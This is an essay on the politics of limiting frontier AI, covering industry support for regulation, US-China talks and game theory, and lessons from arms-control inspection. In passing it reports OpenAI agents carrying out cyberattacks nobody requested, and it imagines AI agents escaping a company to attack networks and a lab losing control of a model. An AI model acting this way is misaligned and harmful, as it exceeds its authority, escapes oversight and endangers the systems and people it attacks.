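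Enforcement depends partly on information from Nvidia. The company earns money when it sells a chip, even if a smuggler later takes it to China, so it has little commercial reason to look hard for smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). By Epoch AI's estimates, smuggling was already extensive by the end of 2025. Newsweek reported that Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

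Anthropic takes the opposite side in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, which urges the United States and its allies to protect their lead in compute and avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. The company presents this as a defence of democracy, but it also competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips. Stigler observed that butter producers want to suppress margarine, which is a substitute for their product, and Chinese models are substitutes for Anthropic's. Chinese developers are Nvidia's customers, however. AI companies therefore have different interests in chip controls, and a government that listens to them still has to decide which ones to believe.

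### Why a company might ask for a limit

A developer can sensibly support a legal limit that it would never adopt alone. The invented numbers below show how one company's value, in billions of dollars, would change if it slowed its work by a few months.

| | It slows alone | A law makes all developers slow |
|---|---|---|
| Later sales | −1 | −1 |
| Customers lost to rivals | −4 | 0 |
| Lower risk of an AI disaster | +0.5 | +2 |
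| Total | −4.5 | +1 |

If an AI company slows down alone, it loses customers and makes the world only slightly safer, since its rivals carry on. A law that slows every company keeps the company from losing customers to rivals and makes the world safer than it could alone. So a company can, without hypocrisy, refuse to slow down today while asking the government to make everyone do so.

A company that cares nothing about safety could make the same request. Suppose the last gain is zero, but a smaller rival cannot afford to comply with the law, and its customers are worth 3 to the company. The law then costs the company 1 in later sales and brings in 3 from the rival's customers, a net gain of 2. Both companies might sign the same public letter, so readers cannot infer their motives from the letter alone.

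### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The statement now has 1,171 signatories. They fear that AI systems will soon automate AI research and make progress too fast for people to control. They also point out that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

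The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The request required very little of companies, which may be why so many senior people could sign it, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One signatory, John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

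Employees can also put pressure on their companies, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily change jobs. Reis cites the Google staff who in 2018 pressed the company to leave Project Maven, an American military AI programme, but notes signs that such resistance has since weakened. When executives and employees sign the same statement, it is hard to tell whether the staff are pushing their company or supporting its policy.

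In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was responding to faster progress in AI-assisted AI research and to an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. Amodei said the rest would need government support, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

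*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Supporters included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days earlier, which fits the company's interests, because developers that train models more slowly may buy fewer chips.

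In November 2026, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

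The companies found little support in Washington, where lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI executives as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had already told the companies in September to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return. He preferred to make developers pay for the harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). After Amodei's November proposal, Sacks accused him of "regulatory capture", VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. When that article appeared, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all known to have asked for strict limits.

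Members of Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

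Under a simple version of Stigler's theory, a rich, concentrated industry that asks for regulation should get it. The leading AI developers have asked and not got it. But their opponents include other parts of the industry, and capture can also result in a lack of regulation. Lancieri and colleagues saw Trump's early AI policy, which removed safety requirements, as closer to the industry's commercial interests. Sacks's charge of capture could therefore apply to the light regulation he defends as well as to the rules Amodei wants.

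### Telling sincere support from self-serving support

Voluntary action before a law exists is better evidence of a company's intentions than a speech. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A company that expected evaluators to find serious failures would have a reason to keep them out. Anthropic also began its own version of the proposed wait, according to Parekh, but it lasts 14 days, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants to require by law. The gap fits the table, in which a company accepts a larger sacrifice if its rivals must make it too. But a company that only wanted to appear responsible might also choose a short wait.

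The political scientist Dave Karpf is unconvinced by Amodei's call for pacing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the call. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. The sale raises money for growth and brings in shareholders who expect more of it. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of METR's staff with bank supervisors, because bank supervisors have government penalties behind them, while METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it.

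A company's private drafts can reveal more about its position than its public essays. In June, Anthropic published a framework that would make large developers hire independent evaluators. It included a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not pick a lenient one, according to The Decoder. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would also have overridden some state laws.

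Safety advocates called the leaked bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The bill is the strongest evidence against taking the company's public position at face value, although a lobbyist might also propose a weak bill because a stronger one could not pass. By the following month, Amodei was publicly asking for the government to have the power to block risky training. He may really want this, or he may have been responding to the criticism. Anthropic's lobbying on the bills now in Congress should help show which.

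Who would pay to comply with a rule also matters. Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare small companies that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare. A compute threshold exempts these companies, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. But Gupta and Reddie argue that large firms can absorb the costs of reporting and security much more easily than small ones. A growing challenger would start paying these costs just as it became a serious rival, and Stigler expected industries to seek rules that slow the growth of new firms. If Anthropic supported charges that rise with a developer's size, that would be better evidence that it isn't trying to limit competition than its support for exempting companies that pose no competitive threat.

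Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate "a ruse". Competitors that agree to slow down could use the same meetings to divide markets or hold back cheaper products. If a public body set the pace, the companies would have less need to negotiate with one another. A company whose aim is safety should accept that arrangement, even if the limit were stricter than the companies would choose.

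Positions that change with a company's circumstances are another warning sign. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, the same month he talked of OpenAI leaving the EU. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval for new models would be disastrous, and in September 2026 he backed a slower pace. Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023 and launched a new AI company, xAI, that July. Amodei was already asking for regulation in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller, so he is less likely to have adopted the idea to protect a lead. None of them has had to support a binding limit that would leave their own company behind its rivals.

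Political donations are harder to dismiss than statements because they help decide who writes the law. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million that backs candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to an opposing group. The donations suggest that the leading developers disagreed about regulation more than their joint appeals in September imply.

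On this evidence, Anthropic's support for limits looks more than rhetorical, but its lobbying does not show that it would accept strict ones. Other companies' support has been tested less. Company support can help a treaty whatever the motive, as long as it continues once the limits cost the companies money.

The conditions AI companies attach to an agreement may make other governments less willing to sign it. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit China's access to chips. Those terms would protect American developers' lead and make it easier for them to support an agreement, but they would also make it worth less to the Chinese government, which would have to sign it too.

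## What the United States, China and other states stand to gain or lose

A treaty that capped how capable new frontier models could be, and let inspectors check that developers obeyed, would lower the risk of disaster for everyone, but some countries would give up more than others. The United States would give up part of its lead, China might give up its chance to catch up, and most other countries would give up only models they had hoped to buy.

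### The United States

Under agreed limits on AI development, the United States would lose the most revenue and military advantage, because its companies build most frontier models. It would also risk breakout by China, a secret or sudden advance past those limits. In return, the limits would reduce the chance of an AI disaster and restrict what Chinese developers could build.

Chatham House thinks this trade has no appeal for Washington, which can regulate its own companies whenever it wants. The policy writer Anton Leicht reaches the same conclusion in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He argues that the United States has no AI standards of its own to spread abroad, although some people once hoped it would use a treaty to do so and make life easier for its companies. It wants manufacturing, military bases, intelligence and help with export controls from its allies. In the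 1960s it brought its allies into Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, but Leicht doubts that today's government would make even small concessions for that kind of support.

This argument works for harms that American models cause but is weaker for harms from Chinese models, because no American law can limit what Chinese developers build. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. He proposed that American labs stay ahead.

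Export controls also let the United States hold China back without limiting itself. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened them again, and the new curbs cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A treaty would have to offer Washington something that these controls do not. The main thing it could offer is protection from an accident with an American system, which export controls do not prevent. But a government that thinks such an accident unlikely will see little value in that protection. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

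Bessent also sees the lead as a source of bargaining power. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May he called keeping it "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. If he is right, a cap that let China catch up would remove China's reason to negotiate. But bargaining power is useful only if a government eventually trades it for something, and Bessent did not say what the United States would accept.

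### China

China is behind the United States, so a cap could help or hurt it depending on where negotiators set the level. A cap well above today's best models would suit China best, because it would let Chinese developers catch up while stopping the Americans from pulling further ahead, so American officials have reason to resist it. If the cap instead froze each country at its present level, China would stay second for as long as the treaty lasted. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to be permanently second, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a deal that binds both.

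Inspection is the other large drawback. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Leicht thinks the United States and China would both find such access too politically damaging to allow, because they increasingly treat their best models as strategic secrets. China has the added worry that inspectors counting chips might find smuggled ones.

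China may be able to accept international AI inspections. It already admits international inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This precedent shows that the Chinese government has no fixed objection to inspectors, though not that it would accept AI inspections, since model weights are easier to steal than a chemical plant and probably worth more. Its answer may depend on what the inspectors want to see and what China gets in return.

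Access to American chips, an obvious thing to offer China, may be losing value. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. If Beijing is discouraging purchases, it is accepting slower progress now in return for independence later. Bessent had a motive for saying this, as the administration was under pressure over chip sales. But his claim fits the view of Chinese commentators, reported by Asia Times (2026), that more American curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

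The United States and China both have a lot of money at stake in AI. Chatham House cites a forecast that Chinese AI investment would grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion, and puts reported private investment in the United States at $110 billion. The American figure covers only private money, so the two are not directly comparable.

China can also gain from negotiations that never produce a treaty. Talks make its leaders look cooperative and may delay new American restrictions. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen said Xi's aim at the 2026 summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". A former Chinese diplomat told the same reporters that Beijing now carries out its promises step by step, which leaves it something to withhold if Washington gets tougher. China might likewise sign an AI treaty but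 delay the parts that burden it most.

### The European Union

The European Union would lose relatively little from a cap, since few of its companies build frontier models. A cap would also reduce the disadvantage that companies say the EU's own AI Act creates for Europe, because American and Chinese developers would have to obey similar limits.

The EU has become less interested in strict rules. Chatham House attributes this to pressure from industry, fear of American retaliation and a desire for growth. It also says other countries have not copied the AI Act, although Brussels hoped they would. Some have turned away from binding regulation, while others prefer to deal directly with the United States or China.

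European leaders also have a credibility problem, because they would be asking others to give up an industry that Europe mostly lacks. Leicht warns that the leading powers might see a European treaty proposal as a trick to help Europe catch up. Europe does have some leverage, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the AI Act applies to any developer that sells in Europe. But using either against American companies would risk the retaliation that European governments fear. The EU is therefore likely to join a treaty that the United States and China had already agreed on, but poorly placed to bring one about.

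### Countries that mainly want access

Most countries build no frontier models and depend on American or Chinese technology. According to Chatham House, many developing countries care more about getting chips, data and computing power than about writing rules. Somewhat richer countries have also lost interest in strict governance because they fear being shut out. A cap would protect these countries from accidents they could not prevent, but it would also delay models they want for medicine, education or business. They might also suspect the two leading powers of using safety as an excuse to keep the technology to themselves.

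Access gives both powers influence over such countries. China announced AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to Asia Times. Leicht argues that no government wants to lose its supply of American chips and models by backing a process led by China. A treaty backed by only one of the two powers would therefore struggle to attract other countries.

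Leicht also doubts that many governments understand what is at stake, citing the muted response to the American chip rule of January 2025, which gave only its top tier of countries unlimited access to AI chips. Leicht argues that if foreign ministries had grasped how much AI computing power would matter to their security and economies, they would have fought over their places. India would have done all it could to stay out of the second tier, and the EU would have protested loudly because the rule split its members between the top two tiers. Leicht saw little of this and concluded that diplomats were unaware of what was happening in AI.

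The response is weaker evidence than Leicht suggests. The Biden administration published the rule a week before Trump took office, so a government that disliked it could reasonably wait to see whether the new president would keep it. The European Commission did object publicly on the day the rule came out. The United Arab Emirates, which was also in the second tier, negotiated directly with Trump and reached an outline deal in May 2025 to buy large numbers of advanced chips. Some governments evidently understood the value of access and preferred to bargain privately rather than complain in public.

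Leicht worries more broadly that a government may change its view of its own interests during a negotiation. A country that sees AI as a copyright problem will make different concessions from one that sees it as a weapon. Diplomats may spend two years on a compromise, only for their leaders to realize the issue matters more than they thought and start again. The EU AI Act nearly failed in this way after ChatGPT's release.

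Access-seeking countries also matter to a treaty because they host data centres where a company could rent computing power to escape the cap. A treaty between the United States and China would depend on these countries refusing such customers, although each could earn money by accepting them.

### When restraint is rational

Chatham House calls the relationship between the United States and China a deadlock, but its explanation contains two separate problems. It says the United States has no incentive to accept limits and China cannot accept inspection. The second problem is about how a treaty would work, so a cheaper or less intrusive method of inspection might change China's answer without making the treaty any more attractive to the United States.

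By contrast, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that governments can constrain development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

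Commentators disagree about which game the United States and China are playing. An article in China-US Focus treats AI governance as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country's pursuit of its own interest damages both. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says the competition looks more like a stag hunt. Restraint is not rational for either country in a prisoners' dilemma, so Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds only if they are right about the payoffs.

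In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits catches nothing. The table compares this game with the prisoners' dilemma, using invented payoffs for one country. Its rival has the same choices and payoffs.

| | Prisoners' dilemma: rival restrains | Prisoners' dilemma: rival races | Stag hunt: rival restrains | Stag hunt: rival races |
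|---|---|---|---|---|
| This country restrains | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| This country races | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The only difference is the payoff for racing while the rival restrains, which falls from 4 to 2. In the stag hunt, a country does best to restrain if it expects its rival to restrain (a payoff of 3), and to race if it expects its rival to race (a payoff of 2). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country would gain by changing course alone.

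In a stag hunt, assurance, meaning good evidence that the rival is holding back, can be enough to make restraint worthwhile. Suppose a country thinks its rival will restrain with probability p. Restraint earns it 3p + 1(1 − p) on average and racing earns it 2, so restraint is at least as good when p is 50% or more. In the prisoners' dilemma, racing earns 1 more than restraint at every value of p. Even a country certain of its rival's restraint would race, so a treaty would have to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty. Wagman (2026) makes a stag-hunt argument in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, reasoning that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

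*A Theory of International AI Coordination* points out that what matters is how each government sees the payoffs. A fear of disaster could turn one game into the other. In the table below, the payoffs are those of the prisoners' dilemma, except that any race, by one country or both, brings the same chance of a disaster that each would value at −16. The last column shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should hold back too.

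| Chance of disaster | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | No level is enough |
| 5% | 3 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 100% |
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 47% |
| 20% | 3 | 0 | −1.6 | −2.4 | 21% |

With these numbers, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster rises above 5%. But even at 20%, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. The rival would create the danger anyway, so a country that held back would lose the race without becoming safer.

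That changes if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose one country racing brings a 10% chance of disaster and two bring 20%. A country whose rival is racing would then get −1.6 by joining in and −0.7 by holding back. It would do better to hold back whatever the rival did, so neither side would need assurance about the other. Martin and Kelly's conclusion then holds without conditions, whereas in an ordinary stag hunt mutual restraint is rational only for countries that expect it of each other.

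A government may also see defeat as far worse than these tables assume. Chatham House describes superintelligence as a prize that could give the winner an advantage no rival could match, and losing the race as an existential risk. If restraining alone in the simple stag hunt were worth −10 instead of 1, the confidence a government needs that its rival will also show restraint would rise from 50% to 92%. Two governments could both prefer mutual restraint and still race, because neither could be that sure of the other.

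A country's interest in a treaty also depends on its odds of winning. Suppose winning a race is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and losing 1, with no risk of disaster. A country with an even chance of winning would value the race at 2.5 and prefer restraint. If it thought it had an 80% chance, it would value the race at 3.4 and turn down a treaty. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, partly because it preserves the existing balance of power. The calculation supports this and suggests that American interest in a treaty would grow if China narrowed the gap. But a close race also makes cheating more attractive, since a short period of secret work could put the cheater ahead.

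So Chatham House's disagreement with Martin and Kelly is largely about facts and beliefs: how likely a disaster is, whether each extra racer makes it more likely, how bad defeat would be, and who would win. Game theory cannot supply these estimates. The two governments' conduct gives some indication of their own estimates.

### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

The United States and China held one round of official AI talks before Trump returned to office, in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then narrowed international work on AI safety to cybersecurity and alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* explains that Washington recognised a danger of catastrophic harm to national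 security in these areas.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI.

The large international meetings held in July set no limit on frontier models. China signed its 28 partnerships in Shanghai. The UN General Assembly had scheduled its Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva that month, without power to make binding rules. Reuters reported on 21 July that American and Chinese officials would meet in September for their first AI dialogue under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

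By then, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Chatham House's description of AI as a peripheral concern for decision-makers was therefore soon out of date, though Chatham House had expected that to change within two years.

At the talks in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), although an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai had predicted that the trade negotiators now running the AI talks would deal with them. Leaving chips out made a small agreement easier but removed the most obvious thing the two sides could have traded for a larger one.

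The September summit in Washington produced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI, but no treaty. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one still calls it AI.

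Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

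On 10 November Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

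Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A new American rule restricting China's access to AI chips took effect the same day. The Chinese government's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, though Beijing has promised to retaliate against such curbs. A day later, Bessent announced the promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. He said competition over AI would not affect it, which is plausible because the promise does not require either country to slow down. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in Miami in mid-December.

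### Why the two governments chose an incident channel

An incident channel requires little of either government, since neither has to reveal its model weights, admit inspectors or delay a product. Each gets a chance of early warning and a way to explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) similarly argues that wider safety cooperation would serve American security even if the United States did not trust China or slow down.

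The channel is self-enforcing for some incidents but not for others. If a group of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, China would probably notice, so the United States would have a strong reason to say quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and regained it before any harm spread, Beijing would gain little by sending a warning, which would reveal a weakness and perhaps also how advanced the model was. The channel may work best for incidents that the other country would have discovered anyway.

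Defining "incident" could narrow this gap by naming the events that each side must report, but a duty to report is useful only if someone can find out about unreported events. The agreement provides no way to do this, which makes it easy to sign. Like the shallow environmental treaties, it will probably have a good compliance record whether or not it makes anyone safer.

The events of 2026 count against Chatham House's claim that global discussions of AI governance have come to a standstill. But they fit its judgement that an enforceable agreement is not politically feasible for either the United States or China at present, because neither government accepted a limit on frontier development and both kept trying to strengthen their own position during talks. They also fit Leicht's expectation that the United States would prefer bilateral bargains to international institutions.

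None of this refutes Martin and Kelly. Two countries in a prisoners' dilemma will race, and so will two countries in a stag hunt if neither has assurance about the other. An incident channel provides almost no such assurance. In either game, the countries would welcome an easy way to avoid misunderstandings, so their choice of an incident channel is weak evidence of which game they are in.

American statements give a better clue. Trump doubts the danger and refuses guardrails in order to stay ahead, so he seems to rank winning above mutual restraint. That would put the United States in a prisoners' dilemma, or in a deadlock if it also prefers an open race to a mutual cap. But Trump may be overstating his position to get better terms, and his officials stress different things. Kratsios warned against global governance, while Bessent wanted to compare methods for testing models.

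China's preferences are harder to infer. Xi's calls for safety cooperation would make sense if he feared losing control of AI, but also if he only wanted to slow a rival that was ahead. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each government sees the other as the problem, so each can present its own caution as a response to the other's conduct.

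A concrete offer would reveal more about the two governments' priorities than further statements would. Suppose one government proposed a cap that applied equally to both countries, with inspections that both could afford. A government that feared disaster more than it wanted to win would have reason to negotiate the details, while one that cared more about winning would refuse, or accept only if it thought it could cheat. Neither government announced such an offer at any of the three summits.

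## What inspection costs and how long it protects the parties

Inspection costs money, and it can expose secrets that would help a rival in a later conflict. Either problem can prevent a treaty that both sides would otherwise welcome. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the exposure of secrets is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their weapons. The economist Li Gan has studied the expense and finds that a pause in AI development needs more monitoring the longer it lasts.

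### How much an inspector can safely see

The world's armed forces cost $2.7 trillion in 2016. Rivals could often save part of that money by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons, but they seldom agree to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. They set out to explain why states so often refuse inspection.

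The model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each round, the watching state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly action, such as sanctions, an arms build-up of its own, or war. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest secretly in weapons. Inspectors make the watching state more likely to notice the investment. They may also learn things that would help the watching state win a war, such as where the other side's defences are weak.

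A deal saves both states the cost of arming and responding, so the watching state can offer part of the saving as a reward for restraint. The other state will comply if cheating is likely enough to lose it the reward. Sometimes spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough without inspectors. Where they can't, inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency-security trade-off.

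In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however valuable a successful breakout might be. With perfect inspection, the watching state would notice a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so cheating would bring no military advantage. Distrust alone therefore cannot prevent an agreement in the model. The obstacle is that the watching state cannot credibly promise to ignore whatever else it learns.

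### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The agency that had hidden the programmes, the Special Security Office, also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who inspected it would learn how to reach him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Nearly all the visits Iraq blocked were to sites tied to his security, including his palaces. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A Chinese or American refusal to admit AI inspectors would be just as hard to interpret.

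Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed in Washington and London. The treaties needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. Aircraft were harder to limit, since a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections for air and land forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its military stocks were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government may want to hide its weakness as much as its strength, and an AI developer that is further behind than its rivals believe would have the same motive.

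The United States and the Soviet Union got around the problem in the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. Early in the talks, the Americans had proposed inspections at any time and place, but they later realised they could not accept these themselves. They then proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military power.

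According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how much was at stake, but not how often the trade-off prevented a deal. Other things changed along with the sensor, including the Soviet leadership. The documents Coe and Vaynman cite are more persuasive, because officials on several sides described the trade-off in their own words during the talks.

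### Technologies with civilian and military uses

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology determine how much this complicates inspection. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armies and businesses use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might find. They classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

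| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Few obstacles to a deal: long-range missiles after 1970 | Deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| Military use hard to recognise | Deals with intrusive inspections: nuclear fuel | Almost no deals: cyber weapons, drones |

Nuclear inspectors need to look closely because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. States can usually tolerate close inspection, since a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Anti-satellite weapons are harder to deal with because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1970s armies and businesses were using satellites for many purposes. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle included on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks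 failed between 1978 and 1989.

American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue instead that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into underground silos while its space rockets still stood on open launch pads. Both changes probably helped. If the visible difference mattered, a treaty could make inspection easier by requiring permitted and forbidden activities to take place in facilities that look different.

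Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst category because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and both armies and businesses are likely to use AI for almost everything. They expect attempts to limit military AI to fail, and suggest rules about behaviour instead. The American and Chinese promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is one such rule. But a government can respond to a violation of such a rule only after it has happened.

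*The Manhattan Trap* accepts this judgement for AI in general but makes an exception for superintelligence. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which are easy to spot, and no army or business could depend on a superintelligent system before one existed. Governments could also keep the training sites apart from the computers that run military AI. But developers use the same chips to train new models and to serve customers, so a data centre's size does not show which they are doing there. The exception would also fail, as the paper acknowledges, if developers learned to train such systems across many small sites. The argument is therefore more convincing for a cap on the largest training runs than for wider limits on AI research or use.

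### When rivals accept intrusive inspection

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that political upheaval inside a country makes its rivals more likely to sign an agreement with it, because they become less sure of what it wants.

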